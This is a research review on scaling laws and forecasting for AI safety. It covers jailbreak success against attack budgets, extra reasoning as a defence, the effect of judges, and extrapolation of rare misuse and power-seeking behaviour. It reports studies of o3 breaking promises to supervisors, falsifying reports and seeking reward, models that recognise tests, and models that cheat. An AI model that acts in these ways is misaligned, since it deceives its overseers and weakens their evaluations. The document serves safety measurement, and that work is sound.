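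Howe and colleagues plotted the computation an attacker needed for a 2% success rate against the computation used for adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the slope was below 1 for every model they studied. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who uses four times as much computation forces the attacker to use only twice as much. The attacker therefore had the advantage when both sides increased their computation by the same factor.

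This advantage shrank as the models grew. If the trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more resources than defending it. None of the tested models had reached this point, and the extrapolation mainly concerns one kind of classifier and one defence.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed the public data from these Pythia classifiers according to a plan fixed in advance. The training computation needed to push attack success below 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger would therefore need about four times as much computation for defence. It would need about ten times as much for pretraining, because all Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text. Defensive computation thus grows with model size but falls as a fraction of pretraining computation.

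### When the attacker is another model

Automated attacks often use one language model to write prompts against another. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) studied more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models, using attacks that imitate human red-teamers, who test a system by trying to break it. The attacks' success rate fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

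A logistic curve has this general shape. It makes the log odds of success a straight line in the capability gap:

ln(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = starting value + slope × (attacker's capability − target's capability)

If, for illustration, the starting value is 0 and the slope is 2, success is 50% when the two models are equally capable, 12% when the target is one unit ahead and 2% when it is two units ahead. A fixed model would become easier to attack as stronger attackers became available. The starting value depends partly on the target's safety training, which a capability score does not measure. This may be why early Llama models departed from the general pattern.

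The gap also doesn't account for the attacker's method. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 attacks with the same limit on calls to the target. The table gives the success rates for four of them after up to 100 calls. The first is Hughes and colleagues' method of random changes, and the other three used the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write prompts.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o |
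|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 96.0% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 71.0% | 54.5% |
| TAP | 91.5% | 94.5% | 58.0% | 22.5% | 85.0% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 96.0% | 98.0% | 72.5% | 0% | 63.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 98.5% |

Against gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open models, attack success rates ranged from 0% to 97% with the same attacking model and limit on calls. Capability alone therefore cannot determine the curve. The targets' order of difficulty also depends on the attack. GPT-4o was harder to jailbreak than gpt-oss-20b with random changes, but easier with TAP.

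More encouragingly, two experiments found similar success rates for random changes on GPT-4o. After 100 attempts, Hughes and colleagues measured 49.4%, and He and colleagues, who used a different judge, measured 54.5%. The experiments used 159 and 200 requests, so the difference of 5 points is about one standard error. A curve can therefore be reproducible for one attack on one model even if it doesn't apply to others.

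He and his colleagues also tested their own attack on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. The attack succeeded on 85% of requests within 20 calls. Small attack budgets could therefore still be effective despite newer safeguards, but a single success rate is not enough to determine whether the curve follows a power law.

### More time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them use more computation for these steps. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this extra computation as a defence on OpenAI's 2024 models o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They varied the attacker's resources and how long the models reasoned.

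The defence worked best on tasks with an unambiguous answer. In one set of tests, the attacker filled part of the prompt with examples meant to make the model give a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. More examples raised the attack's success rate, but for any fixed number of examples, the rate tended towards zero as reasoning time grew. The attacker therefore needs more examples to succeed as often against a model that reasons for longer. In some tests, the success rate rose briefly with reasoning time before it fell, apparently because a model with very little time could not work out what the attacker wanted.

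The results were weaker for harmful requests, where an automated attacker needed only a few attempts to succeed at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. More reasoning cannot help a model follow a rule that doesn't clearly cover the case. The attacker often reworded a request so that its harmful purpose disappeared, and the judge counted the model's answer as a successful attack even though the model's own rules allowed it.

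Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning level, between 15.6 and 16.8 at the next three, and 22.6 at the highest. Each average comes from about 20 successful prompts. If the attempts were independent, the standard error would be about 2 attempts at the lowest level and 5 at the highest. The difference between those two levels would then be about two standard errors, and the three middle levels would be indistinguishable from each other. This is reasonable evidence that more reasoning makes the model harder to attack, but there is too little data to fit a curve.

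Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more reasoning can also make smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, more robust, provided the reasoning stays hidden. When attackers could see the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Longer reasoning has more places for harmful material to appear, even if the final answer is a refusal.

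The benefit of extra reasoning may also depend on the protection the model already has. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested models that read images and found that extra reasoning gave a model with only light adversarial training little benefit against a strong attack. The benefit became notable when the attack altered the images less, which kept them closer to the model's training data.

### How judges and stopping rules change the curve

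The choice of judge can double the measured success rate for the same answers. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a model from 2023, 100 times each without any jailbreak. One check counted an answer as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals, and gave a success rate of 100%. A second check used a model to judge whether the answer was specific and convincing, and gave 50%. In a separate test with one answer per request, both checks gave 0%.

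Some answers that passed the first check were incoherent or unrelated to the request. For the same reason, an attack that translates requests into less common languages ranked best of eight under the phrase check, at 96.0%, and worst under the content check, at 2.7%. On one target, many answers only translated the request back into English.

A judge accurate enough for a test with one attempt can be useless for a test with thousands, because its false alarms accumulate. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. The measured success rate is 0.1% after one attempt, 9.5% after 100, 63% after 1,000 and practically 100% after 10,000.

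False alarms can also change the shape of the curve. If their rate is the same for every request, they make the failure rate fall exponentially at large N, as Halder and colleagues found with strong attacks. If the rate varies widely between requests, averaging can turn the judge's mistakes into an approximate power law. Researchers should check by hand the answers the judge flagged late in a run before treating either pattern as a property of the model.

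Missed successes distort the shape of the curve less. If a judge misses half of all harmful answers, regardless of the request, then 1,000 attempts give about the same measured result as 500 attempts with a perfect judge. The exponent b stays the same and a rises by a factor of 2^b, or 1.32 when b is 0.4. A strict judge is therefore better for studying the shape of a curve, although it understates the success rate at any budget.

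How attacks compare can also depend on how many answers each may produce. Nguyen and colleagues first allowed a rewriting attack up to 25 answers per request and a fictional-scenario attack only one, and rewriting led by 32 percentage points. When they limited both to five answers, rewriting trailed by 50 points. They had also reduced the number of separate searches that rewriting could run, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

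Even when attacks are allowed the same number of calls, their ranking can depend on that number. On Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found that TAP scored 60.5% after 5 calls, ahead of random changes at 43.5%, but after 100 calls it scored 91.5%, behind random changes at 96.0%.

Some plateaus occur because the attack runs out of attempts. He and colleagues tried each fixed template once, with random sampling turned off, so an attack with eight templates ended after eight calls and its curve was flat from then on. Sampling several answers to each template might have produced further successes, so the remaining requests were not necessarily safe.

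The stopping rule also affects the average number of calls. He and colleagues stopped at the first success and counted every request that never succeeded as 100 calls. Random changes against gpt-oss-120b needed 60.9 calls on average by this measure, but 29% of the requests never succeeded. Those requests would have needed more than 100 calls, so 60.9 is a lower bound on the true average.

### Predicting a new model's coefficients

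A developer cannot yet reliably predict a new model's attack curve from its size or capability alone. The Tulu versions have the same number of parameters, but the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate varied almost sixfold between them. As Feng and colleagues also found, different attacks scale differently, so a developer needs to fit new constants for each new kind of attack, even on a well-measured model.

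Prediction is more plausible within one family of models trained the same way. A developer can use Canale's exponent for the Pythia classifiers to estimate how much adversarial training a model of intermediate size would need. But Canale also proves that extending such a trend to larger models can be misleading, because if the total effort is a sum of several power laws, the term with the largest exponent may be negligible for small models and dominate for large ones.

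Suppose the effort to defend a model against two kinds of attack is N^0.4 + 0.01·N^1.2, where N here is the model's size relative to the smallest one. Between sizes 1 and 10, the total is close to a single power law with an exponent of 0.42. Extended to size 1,000, that law predicts an effort of 19 units, but the true value is 56. The law fits well up to size 10 because the second attack accounts for only 6% of the effort at that size, but its share grows to 72% at size 1,000.

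A developer could use the capability gap to make a first guess at attack success, because they can measure a model's capability before anyone attacks it. They would still need to run a small trial attack on the finished model to correct that guess for safety training and the method of attack.

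## Can a small test forecast rare behaviour at deployment scale?

A small test can often forecast rare behaviour at deployment scale, but its errors can be very large. A test of about 1,000 queries can usually predict the risk of the worst query among 90,000 to within a factor of ten, provided that all the queries come from the same source. It can't predict the risk from kinds of query that it didn't include.

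The jailbreak budgets discussed so far count an attacker's repeated attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the budget is the number of queries a model receives, whether or not anyone is attacking it. Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send billions a day. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Forecasting rare behaviors*, describes a jailbreak that fails thousands of times in testing but succeeds after a million attempts in use.

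### The risk in a single query

A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that one sampled answer shows a specified behaviour. Many queries that look safe have a p above zero. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful queries to open models without a jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it sampled 10,000 answers per query, 74% of the queries got at least one harmful answer.

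Jones and colleagues compute three risks from these probabilities. The worst-query risk is the highest p among all the queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers each of Q queries once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_Q)

Worst-query risk, the share of queries above a threshold, and aggregate risk can differ greatly. If each of 10,000 queries has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and no query comes near a 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour, is 63%.

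### Extending the tail

A test of 1,000 queries is unlikely to contain a query as risky as the worst in 100,000, so the forecaster has to extrapolate. The method first turns each p into a score, −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and can be any real number, so a forecast on this scale always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

The next step uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If the highest of many independent draws settles into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution must be one of three types. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the chance that a score exceeds z is

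1 − exp(−e^(−(z − z₀)/b))

where z₀ and b are constants. For high z, the inner exponential is tiny, and 1 − e^(−x) is nearly x when x is small. The chance is therefore about e^(−(z − z₀)/b). Setting it equal to 1/Q gives the score that one query in Q exceeds:

z = z₀ + b·ln Q

The top score thus grows linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Undoing the transformation, with a = e^(−z₀), gives

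−ln p = a·Q^(−b)

This is the same power law that Hughes and colleagues fitted to jailbreak success, but it describes the riskiest query instead of a success rate averaged over requests.

Jones and colleagues fit the line to only the ten highest scores in the test. Out of 1,000 queries, the highest-scoring one counts as roughly a 1-in-1,000 query and the tenth highest as a 1-in-100 query. Suppose p is 10⁻⁴ for the first and 10⁻⁶ for the second, and the line passes through both points.

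| Rarity of the query | −ln p | Score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (tested) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (tested) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.065 |

Each tenfold increase in rarity divides −ln p by 1.5. The same line gives the other two risks. About one query in 2.4 billion would have p above 50%. If the law held for all queries, the aggregate risk over 100,000 of them would be about 12%, seven times the forecast for the worst single query.

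The forecast is sensitive to the few points it is based on. Halving the p of the 1-in-1,000 query would lower the forecast for 1 in 100,000 from 1.7% to 0.6%, and doubling it would raise the forecast to 3.9%.

The theoretical case for a straight line is modest. Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel assumption by analogy with model training, where the logarithm of the loss falls steadily as the logarithm of computation grows. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is a little like optimizing for longer. Even if the maxima do approach a Gumbel distribution, the tail may still bend, as it does for Gaussian scores. One Gaussian draw in 100 exceeds 2.33 standard deviations and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09, so a straight line predicts 4.62 for one in 100,000, but the true value is 4.26. The case for the method therefore depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

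### Forecasts of misuse

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries per topic to draw out harmful information. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, all from 2024. For most tests, p was the probability that the target model would output one fixed sentence containing the information, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. Jones and colleagues then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results on a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000.

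The baseline fits a Gaussian to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. It is called log-normal because −ln p then has a log-normal distribution, whereas in Biroli's model of repeated attempts, p itself is log-normal. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Top-ten line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
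| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the worst query, the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. An underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, although 72% of forecasts fell within a factor of ten. The remaining 28% must therefore have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The typical forecast was useful, but a developer with a single forecast could not tell whether it was one of the bad ones. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make.

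Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error for the worst query from 2.0 to 1.3, while the baseline's error barely changed. One would expect this if the highest values in a small sample do not yet show the shape of the tail.

The line's advantage was greatest for behaviour frequency, which the researchers measured with the probability of a single key word. Risky queries become rare so quickly as the threshold rises that a moderate error in the top scores leads to a very large error in the number of queries that cross the threshold.

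A fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm, since a model can give the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checking each answer for a key word. Here p is the probability that an answer to a given query contains that word. Forecasts of the highest p in deployment were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 when the highest p in the test was assumed to hold in deployment. Where the highest p stayed below 50% in the test but exceeded it in deployment, the forecast predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

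The smaller error does not mean the method works better on real answers. With 100 samples per query, the lowest measurable p is 1%, so a forecast within the measurable range can't be wrong by more than a factor of 100. The probability of a fixed sentence can be many powers of ten smaller, so those forecasts can have much larger errors.

The researchers also used their forecasts to choose between two models for writing attack queries, one of which wrote better queries but cost more per query. They chose correctly in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two choices differed by more than a factor of 100, accuracy was 79%.

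### Power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration

Jones and colleagues also applied the method to misaligned choices, with no attacker involved. Developers adapt a model to their products with a system prompt, a standing instruction that might make it a medical or sales assistant. Some system prompts may make the model more inclined to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The researchers asked whether they could use a few hundred system prompts to predict how the most troublesome of tens of thousands would affect the model.

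Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts by combining 21 fields of work, 15 tones and several levels of detail. It also wrote 41 questions on power-seeking, 33 on self-preservation and 33 on self-exfiltration, in which a model moves its parameters or important information to an outside location. Each question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. The same model then answered the questions under each system prompt, and p was the probability that it chose the misaligned action.

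| Forecast | Top-ten line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p on one question, all cases | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Highest p, if the test showed none above 50% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Share of system prompts with p above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The errors are again in powers of ten. Those in the first row are much smaller than in the misuse results, but the forecasts had less room for error, because probabilities on a two-option question are usually much larger than those of a fixed sentence. The second row is closer to a developer's problem, because a forecast is most useful when nothing has gone wrong yet. In that row, the forecast missed p by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the baseline.

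The third row shows the main weakness. Forecasts of the share of system prompts that would make the model prefer the misaligned action were wrong by a factor of about 11 on average. Testing 1,000 system prompts instead of 100 barely changed the error (1.03 versus 1.05). Averaging the forecasts from many different test sets roughly halved the error, but a developer with that much data could also combine it into one large test.

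The method also lost most of its advantage when the researchers combined ten questions into one measure of a trait. The line's average error was then 7 percentage points, compared with 6 for the baseline, although the line was still slightly more accurate when error was measured in powers of ten. This is a significant limitation because a broad tendency arguably matters more than the answer to any one question.

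Jones and colleagues caution that the questions were few and artificial, and that a model's choice between two options may not match what it does in open-ended work. The experiment shows that the top of one model's distribution of answers across system prompts can be forecast. It did not test whether anything similar holds for dispositions across models.

### When the test lacks a rare kind of query

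In the most direct independent test, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), the forecast for the riskiest prompts was too low for all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The test used real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and defined risk as the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. In one example, which Schwarzer and Niekum chose to show a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts gave a forecast 1.8 orders of magnitude below the true value for another 2,050.

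They split the forecast error into three main parts. The first is noise from relying on a few top scores, and it usually pushes the forecast up. The highest of 1,000 scores is treated as a 1-in-1,001 event, but it is often rarer, with a geometric mean of about 1 in 1,800. The fitted line therefore rises too fast. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low.

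The second part comes from curvature. If the tail bends away from a straight line, the forecast may be too high or too low, depending on which way it bends. In an earlier version of the paper, forecasts for other scores on WildChat prompts, such as answer length, were mostly too high. Schwarzer and Niekum attributed this to the scores approaching an upper limit.

The third part, a rare kind of input, can make the forecast far too low. Suppose one prompt in 100 million belongs to a type that reliably makes the model fail. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. If the test contains none, a better formula would not help, because the scores carry no information about that type.

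Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared error about sixtyfold and made the worst leaks less likely. However, the training set already contained the rare kind of attack, so the result does not show that the method would protect against kinds missing from the training set.

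Even the shape of an ordinary tail is hard to estimate. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the toxicity of answers from four open models. Adding noise to one model's input seemed to change the tail index of its toxicity scores, a measure of how heavy the tail is, by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts but only 0.009 with 30,000. The misleading estimate used the top 100 scores, ten times as many as Jones and colleagues fit.

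Zhou's larger runs give the Gumbel assumption some support. After a log transformation of the toxicity scores, the estimated tail index was close to zero in two of the four models, as it would be for a Gumbel tail. It was slightly negative in the other two, which suggests a tail with an upper limit. The support is indirect because the transformation differs from the one Jones and colleagues used, and a tail that is straight on one scale may not be straight on another.

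### Measuring each query more efficiently

Better estimates of p would remove the need for fixed sentences. Angell and colleagues get them by importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. For example, if an answer has a probability of 10% under the unsafe version and one in 10,000 under the original, it appears in about a tenth of the samples, each time with a weight of 0.001. Averaging over all the samples then gives one in 10,000. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

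They used these estimates to predict the highest p among queries outside the test, and the predictions were accurate. But the task was much easier than forecasting behaviour in a real deployment. They took 309 queries with 25 rewordings of each and split them at random, with 30% for the test and 70% for the deployment set. The deployment set was therefore little more than twice as large as the test, and nearly every query in it had other versions of the same query in the test.

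Importance sampling can also focus on inputs instead of answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) finds the regions of the input distribution where a model fails most, samples heavily from them and corrects for the oversampling. It reports that models with more than 99.9% accuracy on a task still differed by up to 2.4 times in their failure rates. An ordinary small test would be unlikely to detect this difference.

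### Which queries, and from whom?

A forecast applies only to the source of queries that the test used. Pernice and Aranguri object, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), that Jones and colleagues' law may reflect how harmfulness varies among the prompts in a dataset more than how a model's answers vary in a given situation. The objection is fair for the law's constants, because a different set of prompts could give another slope for the same model, just as the choice of requests affects b for repeated jailbreak attempts.

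Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful queries without trying to make them more effective. One query had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model, but the most effective of its 25 rewordings had a 19% chance. A test set written in one style could therefore miss the risk from people who ask for the same thing differently.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) found that the probability of extreme behaviour, such as answers that are far too long, varied substantially with the artificial source of prompts. They recommend using these probabilities to compare models under fixed conditions, not to estimate how often the behaviour will occur in use.

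*SCARCE* (2026) also objects that forecasts based on query volume do not give the rate of safety violations across all users when a known fraction of them are attackers. In Jones and colleagues' misuse experiments, every query was an attempt to get harmful information, so a developer would still have to estimate how much real traffic resembles these queries. Jones and colleagues did not study differences between test and deployment queries, and they warn that real attackers may adapt to the model.

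Developers can reduce the mismatch between tests and deployment by testing on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with an older OpenAI model, cut each one after a user's message and had a newer model write the next answer. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these answers with the rates after the newer model's release. For three GPT-5-series models, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched.

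Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Traffic therefore changed little enough between these models that old conversations were still a useful guide. But this result only covers misbehaviour that was common enough to count, and the rarest queries could change more.

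Williams and colleagues point out that replaying a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. In principle, a developer could score how close each replayed answer came to failure and extrapolate from the top scores, as Jones and colleagues do. The test queries would then be realistic, but the forecast would still depend on the shape of the tail of the score distribution.

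### If the model can recognize the test

The forecast also assumes that the model has the same p in testing and in use. If the model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the measured scores would be too low, and the forecast would be wrong because it relies on a line fitted to those scores. More test queries of the same kind would not correct the error.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognizable tests are by asking GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests, but only 5.4% of those from real ChatGPT conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

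In the alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned openly about being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. A model can recognize a test without behaving differently in it. But Jones and colleagues' questions about shutdown and power look much more like these tests than like ordinary conversations, so if recognizing a test does change the model's behaviour, their power-seeking forecasts are more likely to be skewed than forecasts based on real traffic would be.

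## Could a disposition follow a law of this kind?

A disposition might follow such a law within a single training run, but there is little reason to expect it to do so across successive generations of models. The closest evidence is a trend over four stages of one run.

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in some way across situations, without anyone pushing the model towards it. Claude 2.0's insults in the many-shot experiments were a response to pressure, because they became more common as more examples of insults were added to the prompt. The psychopathic questionnaire answers were also a response to this kind of pressure.

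*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an example closer to a disposition. In coding tasks, a late training version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish the task only by using it. The model usually broke its promise, though nobody asked it to. One task can't establish a disposition, because the model might keep its promises elsewhere, so Højmark and colleagues treat a trait as a property of a model on a stated kind of input.

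### What the known laws have in common

The laws for gold reward, repeated attempts and examples in the prompt share several conditions. The proxy or the attacked model stays fixed, the budget can grow in small steps, and the result is an average over many prompts or requests. Cases such as huge proxy errors or requests that almost never succeed also become rarer in a regular pattern as they get more extreme.

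Of the traits that worry safety researchers, reward-seeking comes closest to having a fixed target. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, is likely to reward, and acts on that. Developers can keep the grader the same throughout a training run. Honesty is harder to define because what counts as a lie differs between a sales pitch and a safety report, though researchers can fix a set of tests. Power-seeking has no obvious target. Training rewards it only where gaining influence or resources helps with a task, so power-seeking depends on which tasks developers choose.

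For all three traits, the budget could be the number of training steps or the amount of computation they use. Researchers can also average each trait over many situations. They can write thousands in which a model might lie, and Højmark and colleagues averaged reward-seeking over 14 sets of coding tasks. The existing questions about power-seeking are fewer and more artificial.

The tails of these distributions are the least understood. The power law for repeated attempts depends on how many requests have a success rate near zero, so a similar law for dishonesty would depend on how many situations almost never lead the model to lie. The promise test in the o3 experiments used about 300 samples per condition, enough to measure an average but not the shape of a tail. The power-seeking forecasts give little reassurance, since their estimates of how many system prompts would cause trouble were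 far off.

### Why a model's generation is not a budget

Each point on a chart of successive models is a new model, unlike the points on a jailbreak curve. Its developers will have changed its training text, its training environments and the behaviour they rewarded. A smooth line through several generations would therefore reflect the developers' past decisions and would not constrain their next one.

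A law can cover separately trained models, but they need to share a training recipe. The laws for model training forecast well across such models because researchers hold the recipe constant and change only the scale, as with the Pythia models. This argument's premise that a law needs a single fixed object is therefore too strong.

There is good evidence for the next premise, that real generations differ in ways that matter for dispositions. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined traits of a version of Google's Gemini after supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived scenario. They traced both mainly to the "teacher", the model that wrote the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, but deleting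 the prompts did not. A developer might change teachers for unrelated reasons and accidentally alter the model's willingness to blackmail.

The argument also assumes that no other quantity could replace the generation number. Researchers could try plotting a trait against capability or total training compute instead. But developers react to what they measure. If one model cheats often, they will probably train its successor to cheat less, and the trend will then depend on which problems they noticed and how hard they worked on them. Goodhart originally made a similar point about regularities that break down once the authorities use them for control.

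However, cheating has not declined steadily from model to model. Højmark and colleagues report that when METR, which tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. Comparing finished models doesn't show how the rate changed during training, so cheating could still follow a smooth law within a single training run.

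Measured cheating rates also depend on the detector. NIST, the US standards agency, used a tool that reads transcripts to find cheating in its own older test records, and had people check each reported case. NIST warns that the tool may have missed some cases, and that the figures show what the tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

### Replies from within one run

Most of these objections are much weaker within a single training run, because developers can keep the data, environments and grader the same as the number of steps grows. The model still trains on its own answers, which change as it learns. But this was also true of Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, and their gold-reward curves were smooth.

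Some changes within a training run are regular enough to extrapolate. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single direction in the model's parameter changes accounts for most of the improvement in reasoning. Its method, AlphaRL, extrapolates along this direction to reach the final performance in fewer training steps. But the training rewards reasoning, whereas dishonesty and power-seeking would usually be side effects.

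Developers can also reward a trait directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits. Scores improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover. This is good evidence that training can shift a broad tendency, as a dispositional law would require, but the size of the shift might still be hard to predict.

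Another reply is that an average can be smooth even if each case changes abruptly, as happens with gold reward when different prompts turn at different points. Suppose a model switches from honest to dishonest in each of 100 situations at some point during training. If the switches are spread evenly over 1,000 steps, average dishonesty rises by one percentage point every ten steps, and the first 300 steps are enough to forecast the rest. If a single change in the model causes nearly all the switches between steps 600 and 620, the first 300 steps show almost no increase from which to forecast the jump.

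This is a serious problem for dispositions in particular, because averaging works best when the cases are independent, and a single disposition affects behavior in many situations. The more general the trait, the more likely the cases are to change together.

### Four stages of the o3 run

A model that seeks reward and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences.

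If the copies use double marks equally often, their beliefs about the grader affect them no more than their beliefs about users. If the first copy uses them much more, the model favors the grader's preference over the users'. Højmark and colleagues measure this as a difference in log odds, ln(rate/(1 − rate)) for the first copy minus the same quantity for the second. The two beliefs need to be opposed because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users share it.

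The researchers checked the method on versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's lean towards the grader.

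They then tested four checkpoints, or copies of a model saved at different points in training, from an o3 run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style, six pairs of authorities and both directions of preference. Averaged over the 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose from the early to the late checkpoints. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. Preferences in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less, so the rise probably doesn't reflect a general improvement in absorbing the documents.

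For honesty, they compared only an early and a late checkpoint. Their documents claimed either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise to the supervisor, and the gap in log odds calculated from those shares.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log odds |
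|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted the grader would favor. The pattern also appeared in a second task, where the model could falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences.

These results show a trend, not a fitted law. The coding-style trend has four data points and the honesty trend has two. An S-shaped curve with four adjustable constants (start, end, midpoint and steepness) could fit almost any steady rise over four points.

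Højmark and colleagues correctly predicted one result on unseen data. The model had increasingly sided with the grader on coding style during training, so they expected the late checkpoint's honesty to be more sensitive to beliefs about the grader, and it was on both tasks. This is notable because coding choices such as quotation marks have little in common with broken promises. But the researchers predicted only the direction of the change, and a developer deciding when to stop training would also need to know its size.

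The trend may not apply to other models either. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is modest evidence, since it was a training course project. Both results could be correct, because the two models were trained differently.

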